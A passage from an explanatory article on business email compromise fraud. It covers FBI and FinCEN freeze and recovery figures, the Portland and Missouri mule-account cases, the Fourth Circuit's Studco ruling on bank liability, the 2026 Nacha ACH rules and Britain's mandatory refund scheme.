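BEC victims can't judge their own chances from the 58%. The 3,900 incidents include other crimes, such as tech support fraud and thefts from hijacked bank accounts, yet they total less than a sixth of the number of BEC complaints. The FBI gives a BEC count only for victims aged 60 or over, and 104 of that group's 642 incidents involved BEC or real estate. The same group filed 4,566 BEC complaints, so the kill chain covered at most about 1 in 44 of them. That share may be higher for companies if they notice the fraud sooner or lose more.

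The team also selects its cases. Taking every complaint that arrives late or without account details would lower the percentage, because the money in those cases is most likely to be gone. Even if every frozen dollar had come from BEC, the total would equal only 22% of the year's BEC losses.

The share frozen used to be higher, at nearly 82% (about $380 million of $462 million) in the FBI's *2020 IC3 Report*. The team has since taken on two and a half times as much money, and probably harder cases. A theft from a hijacked bank account, for example, can involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts. Criminals may also have become faster at emptying mule accounts, but the totals aren't detailed enough to separate that effect from the change in cases.

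### Frozen money and returned money

In its description of the domestic process, the FBI calls the 61% figure a "recovery rate", but it is the share of money frozen, some of which may never reach the victims.

FinCEN publishes both the amount frozen and the amount returned for money sent abroad. According to its *Year in Review for FY 2025*, its Rapid Response Program received reports of $362.6 million in losses that fiscal year, and foreign partners froze $182.2 million of this. BEC accounted for half of the frozen money. Victims got back $95.5 million, which is about 26% of the reported losses and 52% of the frozen money. More may be returned later, but the long-run share is only slightly higher. Since 2015, victims have received $991 million of the $1.76 billion frozen, or 56%.

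A freeze keeps the money in place but doesn't settle who owns it. An account may hold money from several victims, and its owner may claim some of it too. Forfeiture gives ownership of the money to the government, which can then pay the victim. In the Massachusetts union's case, prosecutors filed a forfeiture complaint in June 2024, 17 months after the theft. The Justice Department later won a court order for about $5.3 million of the $6.4 million.

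### A Missouri home buyer and the City of Portland

One report can also protect later victims. In March 2025, after the Missouri home buyer wired more than $1.3 million to a mule account, the Recovery Asset Team asked for a freeze. The receiving bank confirmed the freeze and said the account had also received wires from other victims. Because the account's owner was due to send most of the money on to Hong Kong, the team also started the international process.

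In April, the FBI's Portland office told the team that a city government in Oregon had lost more than $6 million. The team searched its records and found that the money had gone to the same account. According to the FBI's annual report, the earlier freeze led the receiving bank to question the city's bank about the wire, and the city's bank then issued a recall.

Prosecutors describe the case somewhat differently. *United States Files Forfeiture Action to Recover $6.7 Million in Stolen Funds* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon, 2025) identifies the victim as the City of Portland and alleges that a scammer posing as a contractor's employee got into a payment system in February and changed the contractor's bank details. The city reported the diverted payment in March. On April 16, FBI agents with a warrant seized $6,748,680 that was still in the account.

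The FBI's annual report mentions the recall but not the warrant, while the prosecutors mention only the warrant. Both accounts could be right, because a recall is only a request, and a bank holding several victims' money may prefer to wait for a court order.

The city was lucky that the criminals used an account the bank had already frozen. The Missouri complaint would not have helped if they had used a new one. Their choice is also weak evidence that mule accounts able to take such sums are scarce, since a gang with many of them would have little reason to send $6.7 million to one it had already used.

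### Who bears the loss

Studco still owed Olympic Steel, so it paid the four invoices a second time. It then sued 1st Advantage for depositing payments addressed to "Olympic Steel Inc" into Lesa Taylor's account.

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which Virginia has adopted, covers payments in which the name and account number belong to different people. The receiving bank may rely on the number as long as it doesn't know about the mismatch, and it "need not determine whether the name and number refer to the same person".

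The credit union's software generated a warning for each of the four deposits, but nobody read them. It produced hundreds or thousands of such warnings a day, some triggered only by a missing initial. The trial judge decided that reasonable routines would have exposed the fraud at the first payment, and awarded Studco the full amount.

On March 26, 2025, the Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed that decision. Judge Niemeyer wrote that the law requires actual knowledge, so what a careful bank would have discovered doesn't count. In his view, the rule puts the loss on the company that dealt with the impostor, since it could have checked the account number. Studco had reason to check, because the emails came from olysteel.net instead of olysteel.com, had commas where periods belonged, and directed an Ohio steel company's money to a local credit union in Virginia.

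Judge Wynn agreed with the result but not with all the reasoning. He thought a court could infer that someone at 1st Advantage had learned of the mismatch while looking into Taylor's overseas wires, before the last two deposits. But he read the law as letting a payer recover only from its own bank, which would then have to claim from the next bank.

The ruling gives banks an awkward incentive not to read the warnings, because a bank may become liable only if its staff have read them. The title of the law firm Katten's commentary, *The More You Know Can Hurt You*, sums this up well.

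The victim's bank usually owes nothing, because an authorized employee ordered the payment. The victim may have a better claim against its supplier if the criminal wrote from the supplier's hacked email account. Some American courts have assigned the loss to whichever company was better placed to prevent it.

Insurance may cover part of the loss, but many cyber and crime policies cap payments for this kind of fraud well below the policy's main limit, often at $100,000 or $250,000. A $250,000 cap would have left Studco to cover about $309,000 itself, before any deductible. The shop-fitting firm's $48,000 loss would fall under either cap, but some policies pay only if the policyholder made a call-back check, which the firm's bookkeeper didn't do.

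### The 2026 rules for ACH payments

Nacha's rules for the ACH network now require banks to watch for payments like Studco's. Nacha (2026) explains that it used to focus on thieves pulling money out of accounts, but the main threat now comes from frauds that get money sent out of them.

The first phase took effect on March 20, 2026, according to Nacha's *Risk Management Topics*. It covered every bank that sends ACH payments, the largest business senders, and the largest receiving banks. Corporate One's notice to credit unions, *April 2026 Nacha Rules* (2026), lists the thresholds as 6 million payments sent or 10 million received in 2023. American Banker's *New Nacha fraud rules to take effect in 2026* reports that the roughly 175 receiving institutions that met the threshold handle about 70% of the volume. The second phase removed the thresholds on June 19, but Nacha gives the practical date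 as June 22 because of a federal holiday.

Banks must now have procedures reasonably intended to identify payments that are unauthorized or were authorized under "false pretenses", a new term that includes BEC. Businesses that send ACH payments must have them too. If the shop-fitting firm pays any suppliers by ACH, it needs such a procedure, and a mandatory call-back check would be a sensible one.

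The rules don't cover wire transfers, which the firm used to pay the $48,000. They also require monitoring rather than refunds, but they could still affect who pays, because an employee who investigates a suspicious deposit may gain the actual knowledge that the court found missing in Studco's case. The FBI's 2025 figures are too early to show any effect.

### Britain's refunds

Britain requires banks to refund many victims. Under rules that took effect on October 7, 2024, a bank must reimburse up to £85,000 per claim when a criminal tricks a customer into making a transfer within the UK. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. The sending bank can deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud.

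The rules cover individuals, small charities, and businesses with fewer than 10 employees and annual turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €2 million. The shop-fitting firm, with 20 employees, would get nothing. An eight-person company like Abtron could qualify if it were British and its turnover or balance sheet were within the limit. A British home buyer who lost as much as the one in Missouri could claim, but the cap would limit reimbursement to less than a tenth of the loss. The rules do not cover payments sent directly to foreign accounts.

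### Whether banks should pay

The best argument for making banks pay is that the receiving bank has information the victim lacks. Studco couldn't see whose account it was paying into, but 1st Advantage could, and it could also see Taylor withdrawing six figures within about a month. A bank that bears none of the loss has little financial reason to look for mule accounts among its customers, and Britain's even split gives receiving banks one.

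However, the ACH network handles more than 33 billion transfers a year, and Niemeyer warned that reviewing every trivial mismatch would halt it. A credit union that received 1,000 warnings a day and spent three minutes checking each would need 50 hours of staff time a day. Banks would pass the cost on to customers, and might delay genuine payments or close the accounts of innocent people who look like money mules. Guaranteed refunds could also make companies less careful, even though a single phone call would often have prevented the theft.

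A narrower rule could make banks liable only for large payments where the name on the order bears no resemblance to the account holder's. Workload is a weaker objection to this rule because software can tell a missing initial from a completely different name, so nobody would have to read a thousand warnings. The rule would have covered Studco's payments.

The worry about carelessness applies more to companies than to home buyers, because a company pays suppliers all year and can make call-backs a habit. Britain's rules roughly follow this distinction, but a cutoff of 10 employees seems too low. A firm with 20 employees and one bookkeeper is more like a home buyer than like a company with a treasury department.
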